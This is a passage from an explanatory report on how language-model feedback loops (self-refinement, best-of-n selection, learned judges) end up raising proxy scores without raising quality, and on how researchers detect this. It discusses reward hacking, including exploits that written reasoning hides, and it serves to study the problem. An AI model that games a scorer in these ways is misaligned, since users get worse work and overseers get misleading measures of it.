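# Shortcuts in language-model feedback loops: how they arise and how they are detected

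## What a feedback loop is and what counts as a shortcut

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. In a feedback loop, something assesses what the model has written, and the assessment shapes the model's next output, its instructions (the prompt) or the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour (the weights). The assessment may be a score out of ten, a written critique or the result of running a program against tests. Such loops often improve the work, but sometimes they improve only the assessment. This happens when the model takes a shortcut, which is an easier way to get a good assessment than doing the task. Researchers saw the same problem earlier in image classifiers and game-playing programs, and most of the terms come from that work.

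### The parts of a loop

The simplest loops need one model and a few prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote theirs down as a short algorithm. A generator, the model that produces and revises the work, receives a task $x$ and writes a first draft $y_0$. Another prompt asks for feedback on the draft, and another asks for a revision in the light of it. With $M$ for the model and $f_t$ for the feedback on draft $t$:

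$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}}, x, y_t) \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

The model receives the whole history at each revision, which is meant to help it avoid repeating mistakes. It is prompted to give feedback that identifies a particular phrase and proposes a specific action. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, useful feedback points to the one-by-one addition and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2.

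A stopping rule ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds (Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four) or when the feedback indicates that the work is good enough. If that feedback is wrong, the loop ends with the error still in the draft.

This procedure is called self-refinement because one model plays every part. Other loops take their feedback from a person, a set of tests or a different model. A language model that scores or criticises the work is a judge, whether or not it is also the generator. For example, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a judge mark an essay from 1 to 10 and comment on it. The number that the revisions aim to raise is the proxy score. It stands in for true quality, which is how well the work does the intended task. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so researchers estimate it from evidence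 that the loop did not optimise, such as marks from human readers who had no part in the revising.

### Where feedback acts

The same feedback can have very different effects depending on what it changes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organised around this point. Its example is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, trying to fix a reported bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. This kind of feedback affects the current conversation but leaves the model itself unchanged.

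Suppose instead that the agent writes ten patches and keeps the one with the best test results. This practice, called best-of-n selection, uses feedback to choose among patches without improving any of them. If the scorer overrates a bad patch, that patch can be selected. Some search methods use scores earlier, to drop weak lines of reasoning before they are finished.

Feedback can also change something that the agent keeps, such as a prompt that an optimiser rewrites between tasks, a file of notes, or a program that the agent repeatedly revises. Tayal and colleagues warn that a mistake in a saved note carries over to later tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers the last case, in which agents revise code using the results of running it. An easy-to-run measure of performance can then improve while performance under more realistic evaluation stays the same or gets worse.

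Finally, feedback can change the model's weights. A developer collects the agent's successful and failed attempts and trains the model on them, which alters every later conversation, including those about tasks that nobody scored. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates refining a model's outputs from updating its parameters, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of learned scorers, describes reward hacking in both settings. A shortcut lasts roughly as long as whatever it changed, so one confined to a conversation spoils a single piece of work, while one trained into the weights may appear in any later conversation.

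### Shortcut learning and reward hacking

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped scattered earlier observations under the name shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it made reasonably good predictions using hardly any information about the disease.

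Their taxonomy separates four kinds of rule. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same sort. Shortcuts also work on those new examples, but fail when the examples differ in some systematic way, such as scans from a new hospital. The intended solution works in all of these cases. Performance on a test that resembles the training data therefore does not show whether a model has learned a shortcut or the intended solution, however large the test is.

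The term "reward hacking" comes from work on agents that act to collect a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a clever, easy solution that maximises the designer's formal objective but perverts its spirit. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally accompanies cleaning, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, such as when a robot moves a box across the room as asked but knocks over a vase that the reward ignored.

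A formal definition arrived with Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that it earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

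A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. For example, a robot might clean a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values the three rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The definition doesn't cover a rising score with flat quality, as when this robot switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, which raises its proxy from 1 to 2 but still leaves the owner with two clean rooms.

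People who study feedback loops usually want "reward hacking" to include cases where optimising a proxy score raises it while true quality stalls or falls. Pan and colleagues count any case where the judge's ratings climb while quality stagnates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) usefully restricts the term to exploits aimed at the reward or measurement, and uses the broader term "specification gaming" for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its point.

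Skalse and colleagues also proved that, if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions by chance, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. But their definition of hackability requires only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not that any real optimisation process would move from one policy to the other. In an earlier experiment that they cite, with hand-made proxies, optimisation produced reward hacking in five of nine settings. Since nearly every useful score is hackable in principle, it is more informative to study whether hacking happens in a particular loop.

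### What the definition includes

A shortcut is a way of raising the proxy score that does not depend on doing the intended task. This definition is precise enough to work with, although *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition even for classifiers. "Shortcut" refers to a way of getting a score, whereas "reward hacking" refers to the result of optimising. A shortcut can occur without reward hacking, as when a revision improves quality by fixing a real error but also adds a flattering phrase that earns a further point. A shortcut can be detected by keeping the suspect change, removing the work done on the intended task, and checking whether the score still rises.

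A model that fails to improve because it can't find its errors is not taking a shortcut. Madaan and colleagues found that self-refinement barely helped ChatGPT (the 2023 version) with mathematics problems, raising the share solved from 74.8 to 75.0 per cent. It helped so little because the feedback was poor. In 94 per cent of cases the feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the first answers were wrong. Gains passed five points when an outside source could flag a wrong answer. A judge this lenient does leave an opening for shortcuts, since wrong work that merely looks consistent will pass.

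Random scoring error can also look like a shortcut. A judge that scores the same text twice may give it a 6 and then a 7, which the loop would record as progress. Averaging several scores for each draft shrinks this difference toward zero, but a shortcut's gain remains because the judge responds to some feature of the text in the same direction each time.

A legitimate method can look like a shortcut just because it is quick. Suppose the earlier program that adds the numbers from 1 to N is tested only with N = 10. A program that prints 55 passes by a shortcut, while the formula N(N+1)/2 is nearly as short but correct for every N. Surprise is not evidence either way. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, according to an account in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, but the move helped AlphaGo win, which was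 its task. For doubtful cases, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole, since a sound method should keep its score.

We can call a behaviour a shortcut only if someone can say what the intended task was. Dharna and colleagues recount the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course. This was a shortcut because the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race. If they had wanted it to maximise points, the same behaviour would have been a very good solution. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on the observer, and the practical answer is to write the task down before the loop starts.

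### Why intent is left out

Deliberate cheating requires knowing a rule and choosing to get around it. Cheating that raises the score is a shortcut, but most shortcuts don't require cheating. In a 2021 contest on NetHack, a dungeon game where the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back up, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Amodei and colleagues had also observed earlier that when an agent exploits a programming error in its own reward, the error is, to the agent, simply part of how the environment works.

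Intent is also hard to establish. When a patch scores highest of ten because of an accidental flaw in the tests, there may have been no intent. When a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may be misleading. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term implicit reward hacking for cases where the written reasoning is a plausible fabrication that hides the exploit. If the definition required intent, many cases would stay undecided, even though the user gets the same bad summary or broken program whatever happened inside the model.

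Leaving intent out of the definition has a drawback, because knowing whether a shortcut was strategic helps predict what the model will do next. A model that treats the scorer as separate from the task might look for a new exploit after someone repairs the old one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training on harmless-seeming shortcuts can teach models to do this. But whether a shortcut was strategic is a separate question, which one can ask only after finding the shortcut.

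### An invented example

This example loop and its numbers are invented. A generator condenses a twelve-page report on a flood barrier into 150 words. A judge receives the summary and the first two pages of the report, gives a mark out of ten and suggests changes. Outside the loop, a reader who has only the summary answers ten questions about the report, and the number of correct answers is the estimate of the summary's true quality. If the two scales are comparable, the mark minus that number is the proxy gap. The first draft gets a mark of 6, and the reader answers five questions correctly. Here are four possible revisions.

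| What the revision does | Judge's mark | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the cost of the barrier, which is on page one | 6 → 8 | 5 → 7 |
| Adds a sentence claiming to cover every key finding | 6 → 8 | 5 → 5 |
| Drops the conditions on the funding and changes "may" to "will" | 6 → 9 | 5 → 3 |
| Corrects a date that appears only on page nine | 6 → 6 | 5 → 6 |

Adding the cost is an ordinary improvement because readers need the figure and the judge could check it against page one. Claiming to cover every key finding is a shortcut if the mark stays higher when the summary is marked repeatedly, because the same sentence would raise a poor summary's mark just as much. Some doubt remains, since ten questions are a coarse test and might miss a real gain in clarity.

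In the third revision, the judge may have asked for a more decisive tone, and the generator complied. No deliberate cheating is needed for this to be a shortcut, because firm wording raises the score whether or not the report supports it. Here it also misinforms the reader.

The corrected date improves the summary in a way the judge could not detect. The mark stays the same, so there is no shortcut, but the proxy score misses the improvement, and a loop that kept only higher-marked drafts would discard the correction. If a draft combines that correction with the boastful sentence from the second revision, the mark rises from 6 to 8 and the number of questions answered rises from five to six. Together these increases look like real progress, even though the whole gain in the mark came from a shortcut. A rise in both numbers is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is working.

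The second and third revisions, if the gains are real, are examples of in-context reward hacking, which is reward hacking within one conversation or run, with no change to the model's weights. The term is also used more widely for harmful side effects of pursuing a goal. Pan and colleagues contrast their definition with work on a loop that rewrote tweets to win more engagement and made them more toxic in the process. From here on, this report uses only the narrower meaning, in which the score diverges from the quality it is meant to measure. If the flood summary became clearer but also disclosed a resident's home address, that would be a serious harm, but it would not be in-context reward hacking in this sense, because the mark for clarity would still be accurate.

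## How choosing the highest score finds the judge's errors

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, and it can choose badly even when the judge's errors cancel out on average. Drafts the judge overrates are more likely to get the top score than drafts it underrates, so the winning score is usually too high. Each additional draft is another chance for the judge to overrate one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

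### The proxy gap

For a language model, a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible output $y$ for a task $x$. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true quality of an output and $\hat R(x,y)$ the judge's score for it. Averaging over tasks and outputs gives the expected true quality $J$, the expected proxy score $\hat J$ and the proxy gap $g$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)] \qquad g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

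Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses these quantities to compare selection with rewriting prompts and training weights. The sign of over-optimisation is a step, from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, that raises the proxy score and lowers true quality:

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t)$$

The gap alone is a poorer sign, because adding 0.2 to every score widens it by 0.2 without changing which draft wins. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting policy $\pi_0$, to distinguish a judge that scored too high from the start from one whose errors the loop has exploited. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive gap here is negative in their survey.

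### A judge that is nearly right

Wahi's main example has only five possible outputs, so everything can be calculated exactly. For each output, the table gives the chance that a single draft is that output, its true quality, and its scores from two judges.

| Output | Chance per draft | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
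| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A looks like a good judge. It scores outputs a, b and c, which make up 96 per cent of drafts, within 0.10 of their true quality. Its average score for a single draft is 0.30, against an average quality of 0.31. Its serious mistakes are on d and e, which are rare. A random sample of 100 drafts would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no e.

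To find what best-of-n returns, put the outputs in order of score and let $F_i$ be the chance that one draft scores no higher than output $i$. Output $i$ wins when all n drafts score no higher than $i$ but not all of them score lower, so its probability is

$$q_n(i)=F_i^{\,n}-F_{i-1}^{\,n}, \qquad F_0=0.$$

For output e this is $1-0.995^n$, which is about 4 per cent with 8 drafts and over 99 per cent with 1,000. The same formula gives the averages for both judges.

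| Drafts (n) | Proxy A score | True quality under A | Proxy B score | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, selection helps a great deal at first, because it replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. Quality peaks at 8 drafts. After that, d and then e replace c, and by 90 drafts the result is worse on average than taking the first draft. The proxy score rises throughout, so nobody could find the peak in quality by watching it.

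Proxy B overrates output a, the most common one. Quality falls as soon as there are two drafts to choose between, and adding more drafts only makes output a more likely to be chosen. A judge's worst error can be on a common output, which even a short search will find.

Wahi calculated the example from these stated probabilities and reports no new experiments with language models. The example proves that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show how often it operates in real loops.

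### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random scoring error cannot by itself explain the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which the judge's score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution, a draft that scores $s$ points above the average score can be expected to exceed the average quality by

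$$s\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2},$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are the variances of the quality and of the noise.

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, a higher-scoring draft is still better on average, but by only half the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so they concluded that noise was not the only cause. The other cause was probably that the outputs were unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in a judge's training examples, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

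A recent experiment with a real generator fits this explanation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and chose among them with a reward model, a judge trained on human preferences to score answers. They measured true quality by whether the chosen answer was correct. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which contains harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

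In one of their examples, a question gives the weight of Sarah's laundry and asks about Raymond, who does half as much. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 had numbered steps and simple equations, but it halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and so got the wrong result.

Yu and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise typical answers and subtracted a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on GSM8K when choosing among 512 answers rose from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. This supports the idea that unusual answers were causing much of the damage, although the penalty also favoured answers in the expected format, which may explain part of the gain. The penalty would not help with proxy B, because the output it overrates is the most familiar one.

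### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer a general account of these failures, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It has three dynamics:

- **Compression.** What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety, and a judge reduces them all to one score. Very different outputs can then get the same score, as when a valid proof and an invented argument both look convincing.
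- **Amplification.** Optimisation shifts probability towards the outputs that the score overrates, because they are often cheaper to produce than good work.
- **Co-adaptation.** The model and the judge change in response to each other, and they may settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Compression and amplification are enough to produce the decline under proxy A. Co-adaptation would begin if a developer corrected the score of output e to 0.10. Selection would then favour output d, which scores 0.92 but is worth only 0.40, and the developer would have another error to find.

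The hypothesis is useful for organising cases, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" of optimising compressed objectives. Wahi points out that a single number can preserve the full ordering a task needs. If the judge adds a constant $c$ to the true quality of every output, so that $\hat R = R + c$, the scores are wrong but the best draft still wins, and more selection never lowers quality. Quality falls only if the judge misorders outputs that selection reaches.

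Khalaf and colleagues make this condition more precise. According to their analysis, if all the drafts a generator might write are ranked by the judge's score, what happens to true quality at the two ends of the ranking determines how expected quality changes as selection gets stronger.

| Quality at the low-scoring end | Quality at the high-scoring end | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
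| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Immediate decline |

The table's rows may not match what users see in practice, because selection strength in the theory varies continuously and can be weaker than a single draft (n = 1). Proxy B belongs in the reward-hacking row, but its peak lies below n = 1, so anyone using it sees only the decline.

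Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too strong. Suppose a model produces four possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01, listed from the judge's lowest score to its highest, and their true qualities are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The expected quality of the judge's pick is 0.41 with one draft, 0.63 with three, 0.30 with thirty and almost 1 with a thousand, so the curve changes direction twice. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking. Unless this is known, a few measurements at small n are a weak basis for predicting quality at large n.

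### How far selection can move a system

A natural safeguard is to limit how far the loop may move from its starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $d$ here. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n selection it has a simple limit, whatever the judge:

$$d \le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

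With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.20 for 8 drafts and 5.91 for 1,000. It grows slowly but without bound as n increases.

Distance in turn limits how much the proxy gap can widen. Suppose the judge's error, $\hat R-R$, always lies in an interval of width $M$. Then

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

The average of a quantity with range $M$ can differ between two policies by at most $M$ times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$.

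This bound limits only how much the gap grows, so it doesn't account for any error present at the start, and it doesn't guarantee that quality will hold up. If only the number of drafts is known, the bound is too loose to use from 20 drafts onwards, because it exceeds $M$ and the gap can never widen by more than $M$.

In the five-output example, distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to harm. Selecting with proxy B eventually always produces output a, which moves the policy only 0.69 but reduces quality to zero. Selecting among 8 drafts with proxy A moves the policy 1.11 and more than doubles quality. Limiting the length of a prompt optimiser's edits doesn't limit $d$, since one new line of instructions can change behaviour a great deal.

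Wahi gives a separate counterexample to the idea that a method able to move farther from the starting policy is always more open to hacking. The starting policy gives equal probability to three outputs, all worthless, and the judge gives a score of 1 to the second and 0 to the others. One method can either stay at the starting policy or move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280. Another can stay or move to 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15, a distance of only 0.013. The first method's largest possible gap between average judge score and true value is 1/3, which it gets by staying, because its only move makes the overrated output less likely. The second method can reach a gap of 0.4 because its move makes that output more likely.

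This refutes a claim about distance, but it does not quite settle whether more optimisation always means more hacking. The far-moving method's one move lowers the score from 1/3 to 0.15, so no loop maximising the score would choose it. True quality is also zero throughout, so it cannot decline. Proxy A and the judge that only adds a constant are better evidence against the broader claim, because quality improves up to 8 drafts under proxy A and selection never does harm under that judge. However, raising the maximum number of drafts can never reduce the largest gap available, since every smaller number remains an option.

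### Measured over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall of quality systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "gold" scores. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and served as the judges. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R=\sqrt{d}\,(\alpha-\beta\sqrt{d}),$$

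where $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The score peaks at $\sqrt d=\alpha/2\beta$. They chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it successfully at up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more selection. The formula is specific to best-of-n. Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to earn higher scores, followed a different curve and travelled much farther for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using $d$ to compare the two methods.

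They also found that judges with more training data did better, but found no simple way to describe the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this relationship using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest true gain each could deliver. Their theory predicts that the gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M_c}$, where $M_c$ is the number of comparisons. This term rises by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

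For the smallest judge, this prediction explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, against 99.0 per cent for plain $\log M_c$, so the two are hard to tell apart. Growth in proportion to $M_c$ fitted far worse, at 57.1 per cent. The number of drafts one can safely choose from depends on how much the judge has learned, so a number that is safe with one judge may be far too many for another. Both studies, however, used a gold model's score as the measure of true quality, so neither could detect a flaw that the gold model shared with the judges it trained.

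Finding the peak for a particular loop requires some evidence of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration, in which a slower, more trustworthy evaluator also scores a sample of outputs and an algorithm calculates the best n from both sets of scores. They also tested a softer rule that favours high scores without always picking the highest. They constructed a case where the judge was wrong only about the 5 per cent of outputs it scored highest. With around 50 drafts or more, the softer rule, once tuned, produced about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

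## Improvement that the feedback did not cause

A loop can end with better work than it started with even if the critique did nothing. When a revised answer beats the first one, there are several possible causes besides the feedback:

- The first prompt left out a requirement, and the critique prompt supplied it.
- The experiment compared each answer with an answer key and stopped the loop once they matched.
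- The loop made several attempts, and several attempts are more likely to include a good one.
- The score was so easy to raise that almost any further change would have raised it.

To find out whether the feedback helped, researchers have to run the same loop without the information in the feedback and compare the results. Many early experiments compared the final answer only with the first one.

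### A first prompt that left something out

In one of Madaan and colleagues' tests of self-refinement, the model had to write coherent text containing all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first drafts covered 44 per cent of the concepts, and the refined drafts 67 per cent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt did not clearly ask for every concept, while the critique prompt told the model to look for missing ones. They added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts and reran the task on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

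| Prompts | Concepts covered by first draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| First prompt asks for every concept | 81.8% | 75.1% |

With the clearer prompt, a single call to the model did better than seven calls with the old prompt, and self-refinement then made the text worse. The original critique had helped by supplying an instruction that the model should have had from the start. A loop that restates the task properly may still help people who write hasty prompts, but the result seriously weakens the claim that the model could find faults in its own work.

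In the critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar faults in other self-refinement tasks. Some initial prompts contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the prompts for critique and revision were sound. They object similarly to experiments on removing harmful content, in which the initial prompt did not ask for a harmless answer.

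### Stopping when the answer key agrees

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own judgement, without tools, tests or outside information. In 2023, Kim et al. and Shinn et al. reported large gains from loops in which a model reviewed its own answers to reasoning questions. Huang et al. pointed out that those loops used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

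Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for at most two rounds. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

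| Model | Task | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the key, accuracy cannot fall, because the loop never reopens a right answer. If a share $p$ of first answers is right, and each further try at a wrong one succeeds with probability $r$, accuracy after $k$ rounds is

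$$1-(1-p)(1-r)^k.$$

Any $r$ above zero produces an improvement, even if the model is guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that started from GPT-3.5's 75.8 per cent, ignored the critique and picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would reach 81.9 per cent after one round and 87.9 per cent after two. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent, so guessing could account for about twelve of the fourteen percentage points it gained.

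Without the answer key, the model had to decide which answers to keep, and it often chose badly. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. Models can also abandon right answers just because someone questions them, which is a separate problem from failing to find errors.

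The wording of the request does not fully explain the decline, because accuracy also fell when Huang and colleagues used a neutral prompt, which told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect. After two rounds with this prompt, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent on GSM8K, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell only from 91.5 to 90.0 per cent. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered a sample of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo's loss amounts to three questions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that review harmed the weaker models, but much weaker evidence that it harmed the stronger ones. They show no gain for the stronger models either.

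All of these models date from 2023, and unlike many later models, none was trained to reason at length before answering. A model that checks its work while reasoning may fix an error before it gives its first answer, and comparing first and second answers would miss that correction. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that reviews its answer has to find any mistake and then fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. They then labelled the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Human annotators without special expertise did most of the labelling and almost always agreed.

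Five models had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 per cent accuracy when the prompt asked about each step separately. Asking a model to write out its reasoning about every step gave it more chances to mark a correct step as wrong, and its accuracy on solutions without errors dropped.

When Tyen and colleagues instead gave a model the correct location of the mistake and had it backtrack, its accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, with little damage to answers that were already right. So the models were better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. But the known location is partly another answer key, because it identifies the solutions to leave alone. More practically, a small classifier trained on other kinds of puzzle found mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

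A model that cannot find its errors should also struggle to choose the best of its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models write several answers to each question and then pick one, and compared the picks with answers drawn at random from the same set. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. The picks were better than the random answers by a statistically significant margin in only two cases, both on the general-knowledge questions, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points.

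Jiang and colleagues treat this as support for their hypothesis that models are not reliably better at choosing than at answering. The support is fairly weak, because failing to detect a gain does not show that there was none, and the instruction-following test had only 160 items. The strongest models also gained slightly on nearly every task. If models get better at choosing as they improve overall, the finding may not hold for later ones.

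### The same number of attempts

Suppose a model writes a correct program on 10 per cent of its tries, and tests can identify a correct one. Five independent tries will include at least one success 41 per cent of the time. If a repair loop also solves 41 per cent of tasks in five rounds, it has gained nothing from the error messages, even though its success rate is about four times that of the first draft.

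Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They tested debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K against self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers.

| Answers written in total | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no debate yet | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
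| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time, so debate did improve accuracy. But a simple vote among the same number of answers did better, and its lead over debate grew from two percentage points to five. Du and colleagues, who proposed this debate method, had compared it with a vote among only three answers, which made debate look slightly better than voting.

### Scores that rise whatever the critique says

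Jiang and colleagues also reran five of the tasks from Madaan and colleagues. In the task of covering a list of concepts, each revision mostly extended the previous text, often ignoring the latest critique, but the score still rose steadily. In the task of reversing a text's sentiment, the revisions just became more and more positive. In the task of making code more readable, the variable names became longer.

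In acronym writing, by contrast, the model's own scores did not rise steadily, and it often scored a revision lower than the previous draft. When Jiang and colleagues had the model compare the versions directly, it preferred the revised acronym only 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 to 58.7 per cent for revisions on the other four tasks. These preferences are weak evidence, because they depend on the model's ability to choose among its own answers, which the rest of the paper found unreliable.

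For tasks like the concept list, a useful control is a loop that asks for a longer version and gives no critique. If the score rises as much as it does with critique, the critique explains none of the gain.

### What a fair comparison requires

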